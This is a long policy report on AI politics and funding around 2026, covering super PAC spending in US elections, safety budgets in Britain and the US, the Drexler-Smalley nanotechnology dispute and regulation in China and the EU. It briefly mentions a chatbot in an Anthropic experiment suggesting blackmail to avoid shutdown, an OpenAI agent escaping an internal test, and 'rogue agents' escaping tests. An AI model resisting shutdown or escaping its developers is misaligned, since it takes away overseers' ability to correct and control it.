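Other safety groups have tried to reach people through online creators. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

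Popular videos can distort the research they describe. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it got 10 million views. The new word came from a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but the title emphasized that detail more than the researchers had.

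View counts also don't measure how many people a message persuaded. Hank Green, whose science channel made a paid episode with ControlAI, still leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. Paid videos also reached far fewer people than Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. His posts drew more than 150 million views within days, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

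### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Its ads attacked his past work at Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the federal immigration agency, and did not tell Democratic voters that he had regulated AI. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of those contracts, and noted that Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, had co-founded the company.

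Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. HR NEWS, based on federal filings, puts Public First's spending at $13.2 million. Bores lost on 23 June, with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39.1% when 85% of the vote had been counted.

This was Leading the Future's most prominent victory, but its money may not have decided the race. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed Lasher, as did Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent another $10 million to help Lasher. Counting that money, outside spending against Bores came to about $18 million, only slightly more than the spending for him. Voters also did not clearly reject AI regulation, since Hochul had signed the RAISE Act.

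Some observers think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that wants stronger AI rules, said in Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Bores could then present himself as someone AI billionaires feared. But Public First's millions also made him better known, and it is impossible to tell from the result whether the attacks or that money mattered more.

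The campaign caused trouble inside OpenAI before anyone had voted. In May employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's links to the super PAC. Lehane had advised on its creation. On 1 June the company stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it. About ten days later Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction" and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his change of position to pressure from staff.

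NDTV Profit reports that the employees pushed back after the Bores race, but Brockman wrote his message almost two weeks before Bores lost, so the defeat cannot explain his decision. The employees objected to how the super PAC, Leading the Future, was behaving and how it reflected on OpenAI. In July, a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC founded to oppose Leading the Future.

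Leading the Future's position also shifted. By late spring OpenAI had endorsed a strict AI safety bill in Illinois, and Build American AI followed. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, despite having spent millions against its sponsor. OpenAI denies controlling the group, so it is hard to tell whether pressure from employees caused the shift. The group may instead have been responding to polls.

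### What the November results measure

Both networks claimed success in November, and on a simple count Leading the Future did much better.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| General-election spending by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

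The first three rows come from NDTV Profit and the last from HR NEWS. The win rates, about 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of influence because many of the candidates would have won anyway. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. Another group might change more results by raising its candidates' chances from 40% to 55%, yet finish with a much lower win rate.

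Both networks mostly avoided contested general-election races, which received only 5% of their direct spending, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarised. Leading the Future's biggest exception was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Its network spent $4.8 million on her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost. Two other Republicans, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after it spent more than $500,000 on each, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so these defeats are not good evidence that AI money repelled voters.

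Money can still matter in a safe seat, because the primary often decides who wins it. Leading the Future spent about $27 million on primaries, where it thought ads would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But the networks also backed primary front-runners, which can give a group access to them without changing who wins. The New York Times, as quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (2026), found that the networks had ingratiated themselves with people likely to hold power in the next Congress.

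The count also includes winners who are not clearly allies of Leading the Future. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

Campaign spending may have its largest effect on politicians it doesn't target. Bores's experience could persuade other legislators not to sponsor AI bills, and this would not show up in election results. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks that members of Congress are now more afraid of voters than of pro-AI money. That may be true of a public vote on a popular bill, but less so of the quiet politics that Culpepper described. Donors who oppose regulation also have an easier task, because blocking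 or weakening a bill takes fewer allies than passing one.

### Are the companies' warnings advertising?

AI companies have also influenced AI's image by warning about their own products. Some critics consider this marketing, because saying that AI could end civilisation implies that it is powerful enough to be worth buying. Others say the warnings help justify regulation that protects large companies from competitors. Super PACs allied with the industry accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

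The accusation that warnings about AI are marketing is more plausible for some warnings than for others. An executive who calls a new model dangerously powerful may attract customers and investors. But Coxon, who insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", gave up his job. In July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, which would delay their own products.

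Whether regulation favours incumbents depends on what it requires and of whom. A licence for every developer would burden a start-up more than Anthropic. But the main federal draft of 2026 covered only large developers, so it would have burdened Anthropic and OpenAI but not start-ups. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large companies if a law required precautions that Anthropic already takes and they do not.

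The companies reply that rules would cost them money. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce profits if they delayed new models or forced companies to change how their products perform. A delay could be especially expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. The potential loss makes a company's call for binding rules more credible than a warning alone, though a company may call for rules it expects Congress never to pass. While OpenAI's executives asked for federal safety rules, Brockman was helping, with his $25 million, to elect candidates who opposed strict ones.

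People who fear AI have also accused the companies of insincerity. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which more than 1,000 people signed within a week. According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. They think Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, which they do not consider exaggerated.

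Twelve days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic made these sacrifices without waiting for its rivals, so they are better evidence of sincerity than another warning would be. They may not reduce the danger much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

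On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They said they would rather give up superintelligence altogether than give up human control. The proposal could restrain the whole industry, which one company's delay cannot do, but it requires nothing of OpenAI until others agree. Altman had told staff in September that some companies might refuse to slow down.

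A company's motive does not determine whether its claims about AI are true. Andreessen Horowitz would profit if people believed AI was safe, but that does not prove AI is dangerous. Still, people who cannot judge the technical evidence have to decide whom to trust, and it is easy to distrust a company that both sells AI and warns about it. This may partly explain why warnings from AI executives did not move conservatives in Engagious' focus groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates are trying to help AI companies, but he thinks many are "too cozy" with the companies to propose rules that would really hurt them.

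### The race with China

Opponents of strict rules can accept that AI is dangerous and argue that it would be more dangerous if China led its development. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Senate Commerce Committee document cites the race as a reason to oppose state AI laws, and Leading the Future's stated mission includes opposing policies that would let China gain superiority, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

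Framing AI as a race between countries can turn fear of AI into a reason to develop it faster. This works best when the feared harm is something a hostile government might do with AI, such as a cyberattack, because a stronger American industry might deter or defend against it. It works less well for loss of control, because a system that escapes its developers would be no safer if it were American, and rushing development makes an escape more likely.

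The argument depends on how much caution would lower America's chance of winning the race and how much worse a Chinese lead would be. Suppose that a hasty American developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 5% chance, but that caution lowers the chance of an American company winning from 90% to 70%. Racing would then be safer only if a Chinese winner had more than a 27.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If caution lowered the American chance only to 85%, the threshold would rise to 95%. The calculation also assumes that China would not slow down in return, though an agreement between the two governments could lead it to do so.

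People who want more regulation can also appeal to the Chinese threat. Public First supports export limits on advanced chips, which would slow China without slowing American companies. Others have used the threat to discredit opponents. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum claimed that "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some of the local opposition to data centres, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). That month Lorenz revealed that Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors, was paying for videos about the Chinese threat.

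In the CBS News survey in September, most Americans agreed that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Yet Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" argument did not resonate in the places where the party most needed it to. She was explaining a defeat that had many causes. Her account is compatible with the survey, since a voter can want the United States to stay ahead of China and still vote against a candidate who wants a data centre built nearby.

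## How perceived danger and promise direct research money

Governments also respond to hopes and fears about AI through their budgets, which they can raise while a regulatory bill is stuck in committee. Politicians fund the development of technologies they think have promise, but if they think a technology is dangerous, they may either fund work to make it safer or stop funding the whole field. Scientists who depend on public grants therefore cannot be sure whether talk of danger will help or hurt them.

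Perceived promise may be easier to turn into funding than perceived danger. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, for example, a hopeful text about AI and energy raised support for a subsidy more than a worrying text raised support for regulation.

### Disappointment and the Lighthill report

A field can also lose money because its funders stop believing it works, as British AI research did in the 1970s. The Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, had to decide which AI projects to support. Researchers in Edinburgh were pressing it to buy them an American computer, the DEC10, according to an overview published with Lighthill (1973) in *Lighthill 1973 Report*. The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion from James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids.

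Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and robots meant to connect the two. He saw some value in the first two but thought the robots had failed. Programs that solved small puzzles could not handle realistic problems, because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy criticized Lighthill's methods, noting that he claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited authors but no specific papers. Many people have blamed Lighthill's report for the slowdown in British AI research that followed. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) re-examines that history.

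Disappointment with AI is almost the opposite of fear, since people who fear a powerful AI must think somebody could build one. But either can lead to a funding cut, so a smaller budget does not show which was the cause. People who think AI will never work also see no reason to fund safety research. Large-scale British funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a response to Japan's plan for a new generation of computers. Fear of AI had little to do with either the cut or the recovery.

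### Nanotechnology and self-replicating machines

Nanotechnology is a better test of how danger affects research money. The word now covers materials between one and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, but the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave it a more ambitious meaning in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. If they could also copy themselves, manufacturing would become extremely cheap.

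Drexler warned that such machines could also multiply out of control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". In his example, every machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so after ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would have become about 69 billion.

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000. Drexler told Salon (2003) that political leaders had his own concept of nanotechnology in mind at the time. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, and this threatened the field much more than a demand for safety studies would have.

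Many of the scientists and companies working under the name "nanotechnology" were by then making new materials and had no plans for assemblers. Salon described a commercial camp that was anxious to win over cautious investors and preferred not to hear about nanobots destroying the world. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, became the best-known scientific critic of assemblers. He argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that they were impossible because the many "fingers" needed to control a chemical reaction would be too fat to fit into the space, and because the atoms would stick to the fingers.

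In an exchange published on 1 December 2003 and preserved in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's molecular machines, build things without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and accused Drexler of creating a monster that had "scared our children". The New Atlantis conceded that Drexler had warned about the risks for years, but objected that nobody could dismiss his idea because of those risks without showing that the science was wrong.

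Two days after the Drexler-Smalley exchange came out, President George W. Bush signed an act that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. The act also set up a centre to study the technology's social and ethical effects, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*. The exchange was published too late to influence the act, but the dispute behind it could have done so, because the two visions of nanotechnology had clashed at congressional hearings on funding earlier that year, according to Risk Management's *Nanotech's Troubled Past* (2013).

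### Did scientists deny the danger to protect their funding?

The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because he feared they would threaten government funding. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it is hardly a neutral judge of his opponent's motives. The claim is still plausible, because Smalley published his argument the year after Joy's essay, when nanotechnology depended heavily on federal money, and his remark about frightened children was about the field's reputation rather than its chemistry.

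The same facts also fit a chemist who sincerely thought a mistaken idea was frightening people. Smalley gave technical reasons, and they are right or wrong whatever his motives were. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) pointed out that Smalley denied the promise of assemblers along with the peril. People who made new materials lost little by this, because their own projects did not need assemblers. To show that money influenced Smalley, a historian would need more direct evidence, such as letters in which he discussed the effect of Joy's essay on the budget.

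Congress authorised billions for nanotechnology despite its perceived dangers, including some money to study its effects on society. But years later, The New Atlantis reported that none of the federal money had gone to Drexler's version of nanotechnology, not even for the basic experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. Officials may have avoided his version because it was frightening, or because they agreed with Smalley that it would not work.

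AI companies can't easily copy Smalley's defence that the dangerous machine is impossible. Nanotechnologists could say this and still have a product to sell, but AI developers promise investors more capable systems, which are the systems people fear. They can only argue that these systems will be controllable, which gives governments a reason to pay somebody to check whether that is true.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

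British ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, in March 2023 and gave it £100 million the next month. They first presented it as a way to help Britain build and adopt these models safely, so the funding was partly motivated by AI's promise. The taskforce focused more and more on AI's dangers during the year, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

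In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias. Supporters saw this as a logical step that would protect citizens while allowing economic growth, according to the news site Improve the News. The new name may also have protected the institute's budget, since few politicians oppose spending on security.

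That June the government gave the institute £240 million over four years, out of £2 billion for its plan to exploit AI's opportunities, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The institute's funding was to fall from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT (2025)). Inflation would further reduce what that money could buy.

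The government changed course in October 2026 and announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise the institute's yearly budget by two-thirds if spread over three years, or triple it if spent in one.

The extra money was part of a package that techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) put at more than £700 million, including over £415 million for "AI security". Most of the security money was for biosecurity and cyber defence, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Such spending could save many lives, but it is not research into keeping AI systems under human control. The package also had £140 million for British AI companies and technology. The government was therefore paying for both protection from AI and more AI, as Congress had done on a larger scale with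 nanotechnology.

### The American center's $10 million

The American AI Safety Institute continued under a new president but did not grow. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that the new name dropped "safety" but that the center's main tasks stayed much the same.

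The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was about 0.5 per cent of what Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was also less than a fifth of NIST's $55 million for AI, based on figures in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

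For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to increase the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million (the first figure is NIST's own, slightly higher figure for the current level). It also wanted to cut NIST's total budget, excluding projects added by individual legislators, by more than a quarter. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the increase was meant to help the center speed up innovation, help American AI dominate foreign competitors, test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and examine Chinese models. The administration thus justified the request by AI's promise, its dangers and rivalry with other countries, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

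Some legislators wanted much more. Jay Obernolte's bill to give the center a permanent legal basis would authorize $20 million a year. In June 2026 he proposed an amendment raising this to $100 million, the yearly amount in the draft AI act he had released with Lori Trahan. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center would need. On 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, he told a hearing that the right figure was probably close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more resources, since it competes for staff with companies that pay far better.

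An authorisation sets out what Congress may spend, but a separate appropriations law has to supply the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a proposal with $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no separate figure for the center.

By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget was still $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put this at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political interference with its findings, while others hoped being closer to Trump would bring it more money.

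### Philanthropists and AI companies

Private donors spend far more on AI safety than the American government does through this center. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some donations appear twice, when one funder gives through another, and several funders have no figure for 2025.

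| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The 2026 figure is for catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | It had published no list of its AI safety grants by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly other donors' money, given on its advice |
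| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended to two wealthy donors |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its expected giving makes up more than half of the 2026 total. By November its public database showed only about $287 million in grants for the year from the two relevant funds, but the database leaves out some large grants, including one of $160 million. The actual increase since 2025 may therefore be smaller or larger than expected.

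Public opinion probably explains little of this growth. A few rich donors provide most of the money, and two of them, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were worried about AI long before most voters were. Funding also depends on how wealthy donors are, and much of the new wealth comes from AI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, not just AI safety, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

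Anthropic has since listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the opening price. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and it is unclear which causes they will choose.

Money for AI safety may depend more on AI's promise than on its perceived danger. Stan points out that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and that funding for such scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. If an alarming incident lowered their share prices, donors could have less to give when safety research seemed most urgent. Donors who own AI shares may also hesitate to fund work that would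 hurt the companies. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this conflict by donating its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity.

AI companies' own spending on safety is harder to establish because they rarely report it separately. Some have promised computing power instead of money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Much research also serves both safety and the product, so a company can count the same researcher as working on either. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

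### Safety and capability spending compared

Public bodies spend much more on developing and using AI than on testing it for danger, but every available comparison has a weakness.

| Safety money | Larger AI budget | Ratio | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| £240 million for Britain's institute, 2026–30 | £1.6 billion for AI from UK Research and Innovation, 2026–30 | 1 to 7 | Leaves out the £120 million added in October and any safety work within the £1.6 billion |
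| $10 million for the American center, 2026 | $5 billion pledged for AI in government-backed science | 1 to 500 | One year's budget set against a pledge |
| $28 million requested for the center, 2027 | $46 billion requested for military AI infrastructure | 1 to 1,600 | Neither figure was law, and much of the larger one would buy equipment |
| About $570 million from private funders, 2025 | More than $12 billion in Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | 1 to 21 | Anthropic's expenses include its own safety research |

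The British comparison is the fairest because both budgets cover the same four years. The £1.6 billion is the largest single investment that UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, plans for the period, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. If the institute also spends its extra £120 million in those years, the ratio will fall to about 1 to 4.4.

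The American ratios are much less exact. The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), which is not the same as making AI more capable. The White House requested the $46 billion as part of a separate defence package (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Other parts of the American government besides the center also work on AI safety. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred to one.

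The figure for Anthropic's expenses comes from The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*, which gives no breakdown. It covers only one company, so the private funders' share would look much smaller against a total for the whole industry.

These ratios can help in judging which purposes attract money easily, but they don't show how much safety research is enough. Testing a model can cost far less than training it, and a safety institute that could not find qualified staff would gain little from a budget as large as a developer's.

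### Budgets and public attention

If public alarm drives safety budgets, they should rise after attention does, and by more where attention rises more.

| Date | Attention to AI's dangers | Budget decision |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | ChatGPT spreads and the pause letter appears | Britain announces a taskforce, then gives it £100 million |
| June–October 2025 | The major hacking incidents are still to come | Britain plans £60 million a year for its institute |
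| Early June 2026 | The Hugging Face hack is still to come | The White House has requested $28 million for the American center, and a House draft offers $100 million |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the hack | Obernolte again suggests about $100 million |
| October 2026 | Incidents accumulate and websites shut down | Britain adds £120 million for its institute |
| November 2026 | AI is an issue in the American midterms | The American center still has $10 million |

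Ministers announced the taskforce in March 2023, before the pause letter came out later that month, so the letter did not prompt the announcement. It could still have affected the amount of funding or the taskforce's later emphasis on danger. ChatGPT may have prompted both the letter and the taskforce.

In the United States, the Hugging Face hack gave Obernolte a better argument for the amount of funding he already wanted for the center. The administration had also asked for an increase before the hack. Neither proposal had become law by November, so the hack had so far affected politicians' statements about the center more than its funding.

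Britain's October package is the best evidence that perceived danger affects research funding. Ministers outlined it on 24 October, two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the plans to growing concern about such threats. Ministers usually settle most of a budget well before they announce it, so the PHP flaws were probably found too late to explain the whole package, but the earlier incidents happened in time to influence it.

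The Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government would have had little reason to fund such a unit if agents had never escaped their tests.

This does not show that voters caused the spending. British opinion had moved only about four points since 2023, far too little to explain why a government that had planned a flat budget in 2025 then added £120 million. Ministers and their advisers could have reacted to the incidents directly. techUK, which represents the technology industry, had also asked for more money for the institute in its submission before the Budget. Companies that sell AI can gain from taxpayer-funded testing that reassures their customers.

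## Why worried publics get different AI rules in different countries

Public worry alone cannot explain why countries regulate AI differently. British support for regulating AI is about as strong as anywhere, yet Britain still had no law on frontier AI when it gave its AI Security Institute more money in October 2026. The European Union (EU) has had such a law since 2024. China has had binding rules for chatbots since 2023, although people there are unusually hopeful about AI.

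### What people in seven countries want

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is a good basis for comparison because people in all seven countries answered the same questions in the same month. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent saw nine pairs of regulatory proposals, three each on AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals' features varied at random so that researchers could work out how much each feature mattered.

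The 12-point gap between safety and innovation understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. Who would write the rules, and whether they would be national or international, mattered only about a quarter as much as the aim.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preferred aim | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
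|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant preference | International |
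| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No significant preference | International |

China's high score for regulation may partly reflect how people there answer surveys, because Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal. Asking respondents to choose between two proposals removes this problem.

Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but chance could explain the result (p = 0.072). India's result also fell just short of significance, according to the study's supplement. Too few less-educated Indians took part, so Lundgren and Tallberg gave some of their answers up to 17 times the normal weight, which makes the estimate less certain. Without weights, the preference for safety is significant in both countries. Chinese and Indian respondents therefore probably did prefer safety, but less strongly than respondents in the other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest,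 but did not test, that people in China and India care more about growth driven by technology.

Elite respondents, meaning those with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, also had a weaker preference for safety than other respondents and a stronger one for government authority. If politicians and their advisers resemble this group, policy could put less weight on safety than the public wants, even without lobbying. But the survey did not sample politicians, and Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance.

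They conclude that policy does not match public preferences, and not only in the United States. The EU's approach, which they class as favoring safety, government authority and international rules, comes closest to what respondents wanted. China's approach matches those preferences on government authority, only partly on safety, and not on international rules.

That verdict on China compares its policy with the average of all seven countries. Chinese respondents themselves preferred national rules written by the government and had no clear preference for safety, so their government's approach fits their answers fairly well. Britain, which Lundgren and Tallberg did not classify, looks like a worse mismatch. Its respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety and wanted the government to write the rules, but the government has not written any for frontier AI.

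### Do hopeful countries regulate less?

The British are more nervous about AI than most. *The British reserve*, by the polling company Ipsos, reports that 62% of them say products that use AI make them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. Only 29% are excited by such products.

Southeast Asian countries are among the most optimistic about AI, according to *Public Opinion* (2026) from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People who fear AI could expect this too, so whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks is a better measure of optimism. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share who think so rose in many of 30 countries between 2022 and 2025. The previous year's edition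 put that share at 83% in China and 39% in the United States.

The Chinese figure may be too high. Online polls in China reach mostly urban and educated people, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Still, a 44-point gap is unlikely to come from sampling alone.

China's public is more hopeful about AI than Britain's, yet China has many binding AI rules and Britain has few. The EU doesn't show a clear link between public opinion and regulation either, because one law covers 27 countries whatever people in each of them think. These cases show that hope does not always prevent regulation and worry does not always produce it, though they are too few to rule out a weak tendency in that direction across the world.

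Rules could also influence opinion. People may feel more hopeful about AI because they believe their government has it under control, or may want fewer new laws because they think existing ones are adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate, and on which parties they supported.

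This is only a correlation, and someone who already wants strict laws will naturally call a proposal too weak. The finding on parties also differs from that of Lundgren and Tallberg, who found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulation. One reason may be that Cremaschi and colleagues measured political leaning by voting intentions, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about inequality, public ownership and the role of government.

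### China's rules on generated content

China began regulating AI-generated content before most people had used a chatbot. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" have required companies to label realistic fake images, audio and video. In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies brought in the Interim Measures for generative AI, which cover chatbots and similar services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also have the services' security assessed and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

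China's government has kept adding to these rules. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. An article added to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state both to supporting AI research and to monitoring AI's risks more closely.

These rules respond to dangers perceived by the country's leaders rather than its public, and the leaders have mainly acted against uncontrolled information. The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. "Binding" rules can therefore be strict about political speech while doing little about loss of control.

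The Chinese government's control of information also makes public opinion there hard to interpret. The government writes the AI rules and influences what the media report about AI, so it could be responsible for both the strict rules and the public's optimism. It has still taken business interests into account. The first draft of the Interim Measures required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version only asked providers to take effective steps to make it more accurate.

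### The EU's AI Act and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so public alarm about chatbots cannot have started the process. Legislators did add duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. The Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as a way to address AI's risks and help Europe lead in the technology.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, and regulates general-purpose models separately. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) give the current dates.

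| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Telling users when they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Bans on AI designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
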